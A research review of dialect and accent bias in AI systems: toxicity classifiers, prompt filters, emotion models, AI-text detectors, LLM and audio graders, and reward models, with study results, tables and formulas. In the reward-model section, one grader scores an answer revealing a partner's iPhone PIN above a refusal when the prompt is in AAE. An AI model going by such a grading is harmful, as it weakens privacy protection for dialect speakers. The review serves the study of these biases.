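In the smaller set, the classifier was more accurate on AAE even though it wrongly called nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive. This is possible only if inoffensive AAE tweets were scarce. The classifier got 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, so at most about 12% can have been inoffensive. A classifier that learns from such a set to call almost all AAE offensive will usually agree with the annotators. A flag that repeats an annotator's mistake also counts as correct in the table, so the true false alarm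 rates could be higher.

The bias carried over to new tweets. On a separate collection of 56 million, the classifier trained on the smaller set rated AAE tweets 39% likely to be offensive on average, and white-aligned tweets 19%. On tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The survey result is useful because it doesn't depend on a model's guess about dialect. But nobody had labelled these new tweets, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

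"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" also reports an experiment that more directly tests the first step, in which annotators label the text. It collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, with different workers in each condition. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a hint about the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely racial background. All workers answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

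| AAE tweets | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes", offensive to me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Workers called about a fifth fewer African American English tweets offensive to anyone when they were told the tweets' dialect. Telling them the dialect did not have a statistically significant effect on whether they were offended themselves, but the race prompt did.

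The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, but it doesn't show which labels are right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have avoided answering "yes" so as not to seem prejudiced. A panel of AAE speakers would have given a firmer standard. Later work by Sap and others (2022) suggests that annotators' beliefs matter too. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), annotators in that study who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A monitor trained on their labels would flag more harmless AAE posts and miss more of the abuse aimed at Black users.

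### Search terms and the choice of posts

Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so researchers usually choose tweets for annotators to label by searching for words they expect to find in abuse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) examines five Twitter datasets, including one that Davidson had helped to build by searching for terms from an online dictionary of hate speech. That dataset contains too much AAE, because some of the dictionary's words are common in AAE and appear on Twitter far more often than the rest. Most of its AAE tweets therefore contain those words, and few show AAE in ordinary use.

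The researchers trained the same simple kind of classifier on each of the five datasets, then ran all five classifiers on tweets by users who mostly wrote in black-aligned or white-aligned language. The table shows the share of tweets that each classifier put in a harmful category.

| Category | Who labelled the training tweets | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | US crowdworkers | 17.3% | 6.5% |
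| Abusive | Crowdworkers, about half in Venezuela | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Sexist | Feminist and anti-racism activists | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Sexist | The researchers who built the dataset | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Harassment | The researchers who built the dataset | 3.2% | 2.3% |

The gap appears no matter who labelled the data, even when the labellers were activists the dataset's builder chose for their expertise. Careless crowdworkers are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

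Differences in vocabulary could produce some of the gap. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets containing it. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. The classifier trained on Davidson's earlier dataset labeled 58% of the black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech, but it labeled more of the black-aligned tweets as offensive (42% against 35%). Among tweets containing "b\*tch", a different classifier labeled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

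So a handful of words explains much of the disparity, and other features of the wording explain the rest. The researchers could not identify those features because they did not inspect what drove the scores. They also had no human labels for the test tweets. And the model that sorted users by race relied on word frequencies, so some of the words that made a tweet count as black-aligned may also have made it look abusive.

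The n-word example also shows that a classifier can learn from training data to distinguish a word from its use. The HateCheck test suite contains pairs of statements that share a slur or swear word, only one of which is hateful. Sabadin and colleagues report that four systems tested in 2021 handled harmless swearing ("That's a great fucking idea") almost perfectly. On harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, the systems were right only 18% to 40% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to training data that contain plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

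### The same prompt in six varieties

Tweets in different dialects differ in topic and tone as well as grammar, and the Twitter studies could not fully separate these. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving filters for image generators the same request in several varieties. Their harmful SAE prompts came from a benchmark covering subjects such as weapons, drug crimes and political figures. GPT-5.4 produced the harmless ones by expanding captions of ordinary photographs into detailed prompts. It also wrote the versions in the five dialects, 23,080 prompts in all.

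They compared NSFW-T and the OpenAI Moderation API, whose results on AAE appeared earlier, with a third filter, LatentGuard. LatentGuard flags a prompt if its numerical representation is close enough to that of any known harmful concept.

| Variety | NSFW-T false positives | NSFW-T misses | LatentGuard false positives | LatentGuard misses | OpenAI misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
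| AAE | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 74.6% |

The OpenAI filter's false positive rate stayed below 0.3% in every variety, but it missed more harmful prompts in every English dialect. The difference for Indian English was too small to be reliable. The filter's miss rate also rose by 7.7 points from Standard German to Bavarian and by 2.5 points from Modern Standard Arabic to Egyptian Arabic.

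NSFW-T's results varied by dialect. In AAE, it behaved as if its threshold were lower. In Chicano English, the average score of harmless prompts rose by 0.23 and that of harmful prompts by only 0.05, so the filter became worse at telling them apart. A prompt for a photograph of a passenger train at a station, for example, scored 0.15 in SAE and 0.93 in Chicano English. In Indian English the filter's results hardly changed, and in Jamaican English it made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than in SAE. Jamaican English differs a great deal from SAE, so a dialect's distance from the standard evidently does not by itself predict how much worse the filter will perform.

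### A control with typing errors

NSFW-T may react to dialect simply because it reacts to any unusual text. To test this, Kim and colleagues made misspelled copies of the SAE prompts by swapping, deleting and replacing random letters. They used CLIP, a model that represents text and images as lists of numbers, to measure how far each dialect prompt was from its SAE original. They then adjusted the number of errors until the misspelled copy was equally far from the original. They did this five times with different random errors and averaged the results.

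Typing errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, whereas AAE raised it by 16.8 points and Chicano English by 28.2. For example, a prompt about a boy jumping on a skateboard scored 0.05 in SAE, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in AAE. The filter caught fewer harmful prompts when they contained typing errors, probably because the errors garbled the words it relied on, but it caught more when they were written in AAE.

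For the other filters, the typing-error control gives weaker evidence that dialect itself is the cause. Typing errors raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, which was more than dialect did for Chicano, Indian and Jamaican English and only slightly less for AAE and Singaporean English. Most of LatentGuard's false positives on dialect could therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar text. The OpenAI filter's detection rate was 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English and 3.1 points lower in AAE, and typing errors accounted for 2.8 and 1.2 of those points respectively.

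Even for NSFW-T, the control has two weaknesses. It matches the size of the change in CLIP's representation, but NSFW-T is built on a different model, DistilBERT, in which the two changes may differ in size. The more serious weakness is the machine translation, because GPT-5.4 added casual phrases as well as changing the grammar. Its AAE skateboarder does "a sick jump trick and stuff", and the lights on its Chicano English train are "all glowing and stuff". "And stuff" is casual English in any variety. NSFW-T could therefore be penalising slang or a casual tone, and the study had no casual SAE prompts to rule this out. The back-translation check can't rule it out either, because translation into SAE also removes the slang. Someone who types casually in a dialect would be penalised in either case.

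Kim and colleagues also generated images from the prompts. Without any guardrail, Stable Diffusion produced images that two image classifiers scored about equally across all six varieties, so the penalty arises in how the text is handled. PromptGuard, a safeguard that attaches a learned safety instruction to every prompt, distorted about 20% of harmless images for SAE prompts and between 40% and 50% for the dialects. The rate for Indian English was 40%, although the three filters had treated it much like SAE. This measure of distortion is rough because it counts any image that differs too much from the SAE description, so it can also count changes of style or layout.

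### Retraining with more dialect

To test whether the training data could cause the penalty, Kim and colleagues trained their own DistilBERT filters, varying the share of SAE in the training prompts while keeping the total number of prompts constant. They put all six versions of each prompt in either the training set or the test set, so that no filter could succeed by recognising a paraphrase of a prompt it had seen in training. They repeated each setting ten times with different random starting points.

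Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a handful of dialect prompts has little influence. The researchers compared it with GroupDRO, which builds each training batch with equal numbers from twelve groups (harmful and harmless prompts in each of six varieties) and concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error. To separate the effects of these two changes, they also trained filters with balanced batches and the ordinary average error.

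| SAE share of training data | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced batches | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 99.0% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| One sixth | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

At 99.5% SAE, GroupDRO narrowed the gap by 2.3 points, and balanced batches alone narrowed it by 2.2. Balanced batches work because the filter trains repeatedly on the few dialect examples. Dialect groups then no longer have much higher errors than the rest, so concentrating on the worst group adds little. This is convenient for developers, since sampling is easier to change than the training objective. The evidence for the gain is weaker than the table suggests. The gap varied between runs by 5 to 7 points, more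 than twice the improvement, because some runs at 99.5% failed badly and others hardly at all.

Only 1% of the filter's training prompts had to be in dialect, which is about 42 of roughly 4,150 prompts, or eight per dialect. With half that number, the ordinary method still failed in some runs.

A real monitor would probably need many more. The retrained filters were more than 99.9% accurate, which suggests that this test was easy. The harmless prompts were strings of photographic terms such as "35mm lens" and "shallow depth of field", and the harmful ones came from a different source and had a different style. A filter could separate the two by style without learning much about harm, but it could not do the same with social media posts.

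The retraining experiment also points to a cause different from the one in the Twitter data. A filter trained only on SAE had no dialect examples labelled harmful, so it can't have learned to associate dialect with harm. Its harmless training prompts were all in one narrow style, and it may have scored anything outside that style as harmful. Adding a few harmless dialect prompts would correct this. It would do less for a classifier trained on thousands of AAE tweets that annotators had labelled offensive, whose developer would have to change the labels or the choice of tweets. Kim and colleagues show that a lack of dialect in the training data is enough to produce the penalty, but not that it caused the penalty in the original NSFW-T.

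### Anger in African American English

The same kind of error affects monitors that score emotion, which companies use in areas such as hiring and mental health. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) addressed a weakness of the earlier studies by asking AAE speakers to supply the correct labels. They collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014, scored each for the density of AAE features, and drew a sample of 875, about half of them dense in AAE. Three African American AAE speakers labelled the dense tweets, and a mixed group labelled the others.

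SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets with little or no African American English (AAE) and in 60% of the AAE-dense ones. The other three better-performing models made this error less often overall, but their rates also more than doubled on AAE-dense tweets. GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on AAE-dense tweets as on those with little or no AAE, and it missed joy four times as often. Latimer, a version of GPT trained further on texts that include community oral histories, did only slightly better on anger, with a false positive rate 2.6 times as high.

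Dorn and colleagues related each annotator's and each model's answers to individual dialect features to see what drove the labels. The most influential feature for annotators who spoke AAE was "done" for a completed action, as in "she done left already", while for those who did not it was the n-word. The models responded most to phrases such as "his ass", which in AAE can simply mean "him". Sap and colleagues had found an extreme case in Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, which gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

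Three annotators can't represent all AAE speakers, and about a quarter of the dense tweets had a label from only one person. But the AAE speakers agreed well about anger. They also tended to see more emotion in tweets than the other annotators did, which would make a model more likely to be counted as correct when it found anger, so using their labels probably did not create the gap. The rates of 25% and 60% depend on a low cut-off, since the researchers counted an emotion as present at any score of 0.05 or more. A higher cut-off would reduce both rates.

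Dorn and colleagues then mapped the full set of tweets to neighbourhoods. The models predicted more anger where a larger share of residents was African American (a correlation of 0.27) and less where a larger share was white (−0.51). For joy, the correlations were −0.10 and 0.27 respectively. These figures alone don't show error, since nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets and neighbourhoods may differ in how angry people are. But if a city used such a model to map public mood, it could mistake the model's errors on dialect for the actual mood of Black neighbourhoods.

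### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text, which schools and universities use to check students' work, can make false accusations for a quite different reason. A language model tends to choose likely words, so its writing is easy for another language model to predict. Many detectors use this as evidence. The usual measure is entropy, the average surprise of each word or word piece given those before it:

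H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(word i | earlier words)

Perplexity is e raised to the power H, where H is the average negative log-probability (natural log) that a language model assigns to each token in a text. A person writing in a second language may use fewer and more common words, which lowers both numbers and can lead a detector to misclassify their writing as machine-generated. Speech recognition has the reverse problem, because dialect grammar such as the null copula causes errors by being hard to predict.

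Liang and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that Liang's team ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays, which were especially predictable.

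The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues also altered the wording of each. According to the version of the study in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though an AI system had now rewritten parts of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes Turnitin's response that its own detector showed a significant difference only on texts below its 300-word minimum.

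Al Ali and colleagues later ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The best detector in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. The essays have been public for years, so the developer may have trained Plagramme on them, in which case it could do worse on new essays. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to entropy, so something other than predictable wording must explain most of its errors.

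The researchers found no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech in any of three detectors. Plagramme flagged 2% of the essays by non-native writers and 1% of those by Czech schoolchildren. The non-native essays were harder to predict than the children's (an entropy of 3.48 against 3.19). A small vocabulary makes writing more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech has many word endings to get wrong. A detector's bias in English may therefore be a poor guide to its bias in another language.

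The researchers suspect that one of the Czech detectors, which they trained themselves, had learned a different shortcut, which was to treat any rare symbol as a sign of a human author. The files of schoolchildren's essays contained non-breaking spaces, a special character that keeps two words on one line. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector's false positive rate rose from 28% to 58%. Its training data had contained no non-breaking spaces.

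In the largest recent test, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, comparing each original with the version a native-speaking editor had corrected. The documents, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, came from an editing company where one of the researchers works. The rates below are for documents from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as free of AI writing.

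| Detector | How it works | False positives, original | False positives, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Compares predictions across language models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Uses a language model's word probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Trained on labelled examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RoBERTa | Trained on labelled examples | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | Uses how highly a model ranked each word | 100.0% | 100.0% |

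Correction by a native speaker more than halved MAGE's false positive rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's. If detectors penalised non-native English as such, it should have lowered both. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes wording more regular and therefore more predictable, which raises the scores of detectors that rely on prediction. A researcher who pays for careful editing could thus be more likely to be flagged by one detector and less likely to be flagged by another.

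Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same cut-off of 0.5 to all of them, so the rates near 100% may reflect the cut-off more than the detector. They tested no commercial detectors. They also included no AI-written documents, so the study can't show whether Binoculars, which had almost no false positives, would catch the AI-written text that a university wants to find.

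## Models that grade speech and writing directly

Some monitors use a general model instead of a purpose-built classifier. The operator gives the model a recording or text and asks for a score, such as how competent a job applicant seems. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies use AI to transcribe and analyse interview answers, and that AI is also affecting how students are graded. Even if a general model has the speaker's exact words and was never trained on posts labelled offensive, its scores can vary with dialect, probably because it learned from text by people who judge one another by how they speak.

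### Judging a person by dialect

Most of this work builds on *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published in 2024. They adapted the matched-guise method to language models. In the original method, linguists have listeners rate what seem to be different speakers. The researchers put a text in AAE or its SAE equivalent inside a sentence such as "A person who says this is" and measured which adjectives the model was likely to produce next.

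*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) summarises results showing that models were more likely to attach words such as "dirty" and "lazy" to people who tweeted in African American English (AAE). The models also gave AAE speakers less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions. The same models showed little bias when African Americans were named directly, so a developer who checked only what a model wrote about racial groups would have found little wrong. Making models larger or training them on human feedback mostly failed to reduce the prejudice against the dialect, and sometimes made it worse.

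Rita Orji and Chowdhury Abdullah applied the method to housing in a study that won a best paper award at AIES, an AI ethics conference, in October 2026. They gave ten models the same sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, Abdullah says in an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to words such as "reliable" and "irresponsible" as descriptions of the speaker. They asked about the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate to see whether the bias changed as the relationship became closer. They chose housing partly because telephone experiments in the United States had shown that landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income. The models, too, can associate dialects with stereotypes, according to Dalhousie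 News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

Abdullah argues that ordinary testing misses this bias because it lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, not in the text it writes. How much this matters depends on how software uses the model's output. If a letting agency's tool reads only the final word, and the model writes "reliable" for both varieties, a small difference in probability has no effect. If the tool ranks 100 applicants by the probability of "reliable", the same difference can move someone from the shortlist to the rejections.

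### Two versions side by side

Hofmann and colleagues gave the models one text at a time, but software that ranks applicants has to compare people. Kondapally and colleagues therefore tested models with texts shown alone and with texts shown together. They used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in SAE, and asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models were Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024.

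They summarised the gap for each trait with Cohen's d, which divides the average difference between the paired scores by the standard deviation of those differences:

d = mean(SAE score − AAE score) / SD(SAE score − AAE score)

Suppose a model rates five pairs for intelligence and scores the SAE version higher by 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 points. The average difference is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so d is 0.73. If the differences were 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, d would be zero, although the model still scored the two versions differently in two of the five pairs. The researchers therefore also reported the average size of the differences, ignoring direction, which is 0.4 points in both examples before any rescaling.

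When the models rated tweets one at a time, they favoured SAE on every trait, though often only slightly. The value of d was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness in all three models, and below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated both versions together, the gaps widened on most traits. The increase in d was largest for DeepSeek-V3, at about 52% on average. Stating each tweet's dialect in the prompt widened the side-by-side gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini.

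The increase doesn't appear in every model. Other LLaMA models were biased in the same direction, but without dialect labels the side-by-side effects were smaller than in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The design may also exaggerate the bias in a real ranking, because two tweets with the same message differ in little except dialect, whereas two real applicants say different things. Still, a company that audits its ranking tool by scoring one text at a time could badly underestimate the bias.

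Some of the gap may come from the rewriting, which can change slang and tone as well as dialect, as it did in Kim and colleagues' prompts. A tidier tweet could reasonably score higher for articulateness or politeness, but tidiness is a weaker reason to score the original lower for intelligence.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated one tweet at a time, this training reduced d for half of the traits but increased it for several others, including intelligence and rudeness. In side-by-side comparison, it reduced the gap for four traits and increased it for eight. Instructing the model to rate both varieties fairly worked better in some cases, including side-by-side comparison, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

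### German dialects and damaged text

Prejudice against AAE is closely tied to racism in the United States, so dialects elsewhere might not face similar prejudice. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each dialect, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations.

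Each prompt described two writers, one who used dialect and one who used standard German. In one task the model received ten adjectives, five for a trait such as "uneducated" and five for its opposite, and had to assign each adjective to a writer. The researchers calculated a bias score from −1 to 1:

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

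If the model gives the dialect writer four words like "illiterate" and one like "scholarly", and gives the standard writer the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. Random assignment gives a score near zero. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated", so it assigned every adjective according to the stereotype.

In the other task, the models had to make a decision, such as which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which one a stall for farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the decisions about education, meaning that about 95 of every 100 followed the stereotype. Only three of 120 combinations of model, trait and prompt type showed no significant bias. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

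These scores come from prompts that forced the model to choose between two writers. It could not answer that dialect is no evidence of education, and presenting the writers together may itself increase bias. A score of 0.91 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would volunteer such a judgement, but a better guide to how a tool would behave when forced to choose between two candidates.

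To test whether the models were only penalising text that looked faulty, Bui and colleagues added errors to the standard German texts. They altered each word with a probability of 50%, by changing a letter or by deleting, replacing or inserting a word. The models showed a stronger bias against the dialect than against the altered text on every trait except friendliness. For "careless" and "rural", the difference was significant in every model.

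The control is most convincing for "careless". A text with half its words altered looks carelessly written, yet the models associated that trait more strongly with correct dialect. The control is less informative for "rural", because random typing errors don't suggest that a writer lives in the countryside. Dialects do have more speakers outside cities, so a model that guesses "rural" may usually be right. The jobs are more worrying because they involve a conclusion about what a person can do.

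Bui and colleagues also gave the models a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect", in place of the text. The label usually produced more bias than the dialect text did. In the decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons between label and text found a significant difference, and 88% of those showed more bias with the label.

This appears to contradict the 2024 finding that models show little bias when a prompt names African Americans. But developers train models not to disparage racial groups, and that training may not cover people described by how they speak. If so, a note such as "caller speaks AAE", intended to help a monitor interpret the words, could lead it to treat the caller worse. Sap and colleagues found that annotators given similar information about tweets became more lenient, but models may not respond the same way.

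### Accent in audio models

Some newer models process sound directly, without a separate transcript, so an accent can affect their output even when they recognize every word. Researchers at the University of Washington tested two Google models and one OpenAI model on recordings of identical scripts in five accents. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores for job interviews and tests than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, according to *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), a report for the technology news site GeekWire.

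When speakers read identical scripts, differences in their scores cannot come from grammar, vocabulary or content. Whether a lower score is an error depends on what the grader is supposed to measure. A test of spoken English may legitimately include how easy a speaker is to understand, so two people reading the same script might correctly receive different scores. A job interview score should reflect the answer, so two people who read the same answer should receive the same score.

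*VIBE* (2026) compares 12 audio models on open-ended tasks, in which the model writes a free response to a recording. Its measure is a normalised form of total variation distance, which adds up how much the probabilities of different answers change between groups and halves the sum:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

If a model recommends an office job to 60% of speakers with one accent and 50% of speakers with another, and a manual job to the rest of each group, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. The distance shows how much the answers differ but not which group does better.

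On recordings of 24 speakers with different first languages, the average distance on VIBE's scale was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The benchmark's main set of recordings, in which everyone reads the same paragraph, showed the same contrast. The models also ranked similarly on the two sets (correlation 0.76), so a model's sensitivity to accent seems fairly stable.

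The low figure for candidate review is hard to reconcile with the interview scores from the University of Washington. The studies used different speakers and measures, and a model can write nearly the same comments about two people while giving one a lower mark. Developers may also have trained their models to be careful about hiring but not about everyday advice. A low figure on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore accents on another, or even on the same task when it answers in a different form.

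Accent may also affect how well a model serves a speaker. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports a test of three speech models with speakers of six accents, in which a language model scored how helpful the replies were. Across 2,880 scores, accent had no significant overall effect. But LFM2-Audio's replies to speakers with a southern British accent scored an average of 0.59 points higher than its replies to speakers with an Eastern European accent. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the best-served and worst-served accents was 0.14 points.

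The judge also compared replies in pairs. Replies to Eastern European speakers won 142 comparisons and lost 192, a win rate of about 43% excluding ties. When the judge instead picked the best and worst reply from a group, no accent differed reliably from mainstream American English. Only one of several tests gave a clear result, so this is modest evidence of poorer service for Eastern European speakers. The judge declared a tie in 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness, so a check for rudeness would have found almost nothing.

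A picture of the speaker can also change how a model grades speech. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) paired identical recordings of native speakers with pictures of different people. In English, most of the commercial models reported a non-native accent when the picture showed an Asian person, although the recording had none. In Korean, the same models rated speakers as more competent with any picture, and the increase was largest with pictures of white and Black people. A company that uses such models to score video interviews could penalise applicants for an accent they don't have.

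Developers often justify automatic graders by how well they agree with people. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), ratings by Google's Gemini-2.5-pro correlated at 0.64 with human ratings, while human raters correlated at 0.60 with one another. An OpenAI model reached only 0.36. But the voices came from AI systems, and the raters judged their speaking style, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would grade people with different accents. High agreement also doesn't rule out prejudice against an accent, because the human raters may share it.

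### Reward models

A reward model is a grader that works during training. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, then train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. Another model then learns to write answers that score well. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

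P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score A − score B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that A is preferred is 69%. If both scores fall by 0.5 because the question is in AAE, the difference is still 0.8. A penalty that applies equally to both answers therefore shouldn't change which one is preferred. The penalty would matter if an operator used the reward model as a monitor and flagged every answer below a fixed score.

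*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dialect changes which of two answers a reward model scores higher. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and used published rules to convert the prompts and answers into AAE. Some rules changed grammar, and others changed spelling to reflect pronunciation. The researchers counted how often each of 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score.

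All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 models. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it scored an answer that gave a PIN higher. A model trained on such scores would learn a slightly weaker safety rule for people who write in AAE.

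The researchers also compared the raw scores of the same text in the two varieties. The table shows how many of the 17 reward models scored each variety higher.

| Text | SAE higher | AAE higher | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers converted into AAE by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Tweets and speech by AAE speakers, with human translations | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The reward models no longer unanimously preferred SAE when people had written the AAE. AAE-speaking students had rated text produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so the models could have penalised odd text more than AAE. The comparison using human-written texts is also flawed, because those texts were not answers to anything and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt. The loss of accuracy was also measured on rule-converted text, so unnatural wording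 may partly explain it. A similar test on questions and answers written by AAE speakers would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Reward models also tended to favour SAE answers when the prompt was in AAE. Mire and colleagues treat this as a harm but leave open what a chatbot should do, since some AAE speakers might not want a machine to imitate them.

### Where the penalty enters

A grader's bias could come from how it splits text into tokens, what it learned from general text, or later training with reward models. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) looks for differences at each stage using texts that exist in both Standard American English and a dialect. On a benchmark of reasoning problems, every model family Yang tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions.

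Before a language model reads a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokeniser might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. Across the tokenisers Yang tested, AAE needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than the same content in SAE. Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

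Yang tested whether the tokeniser caused the gap in accuracy by making nine models read the problems one character at a time. The gap widened in five of the models and narrowed in four, which is about what chance would produce. But the models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the test can't show what would have happened if they had been trained on characters from the start.

The nine models' average prediction error per token was also 0.56 higher on AAE than on SAE, in natural-log units, so the perplexity of the AAE text was about 75% higher (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75).

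Yang then compared the gradient of each SAE problem with those of several other texts. A gradient is the list of small changes to a model's parameters that would make it predict a given text better. If a model would learn similar things from two texts, their gradients should point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

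| Text compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

A problem in AAE was thus less similar to its own SAE version than two different SAE problems were to each other. Changing the dialect had about the same effect on training as deleting one character in seven.

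Yang interprets this as a sign that models learn less efficiently from dialect, but a simpler explanation accounts for at least some of it. The gradients come from predicting every token, so they reflect spelling and grammar as well as content. A model that already predicts SAE well still has to learn AAE spellings, so its gradients should differ even if it represents the problem's meaning perfectly. The unrelated SAE problems also came from the same benchmark and may share a format. The comparison does establish that meaning contributes little to the gradient compared with form.

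Yang gave ten reward models each problem in both SAE and AAE, paired with the same correct answer. Eight gave significantly different scores overall, but which dialect scored higher depended on the subject.

| Type of problem | Average score for SAE minus AAE |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

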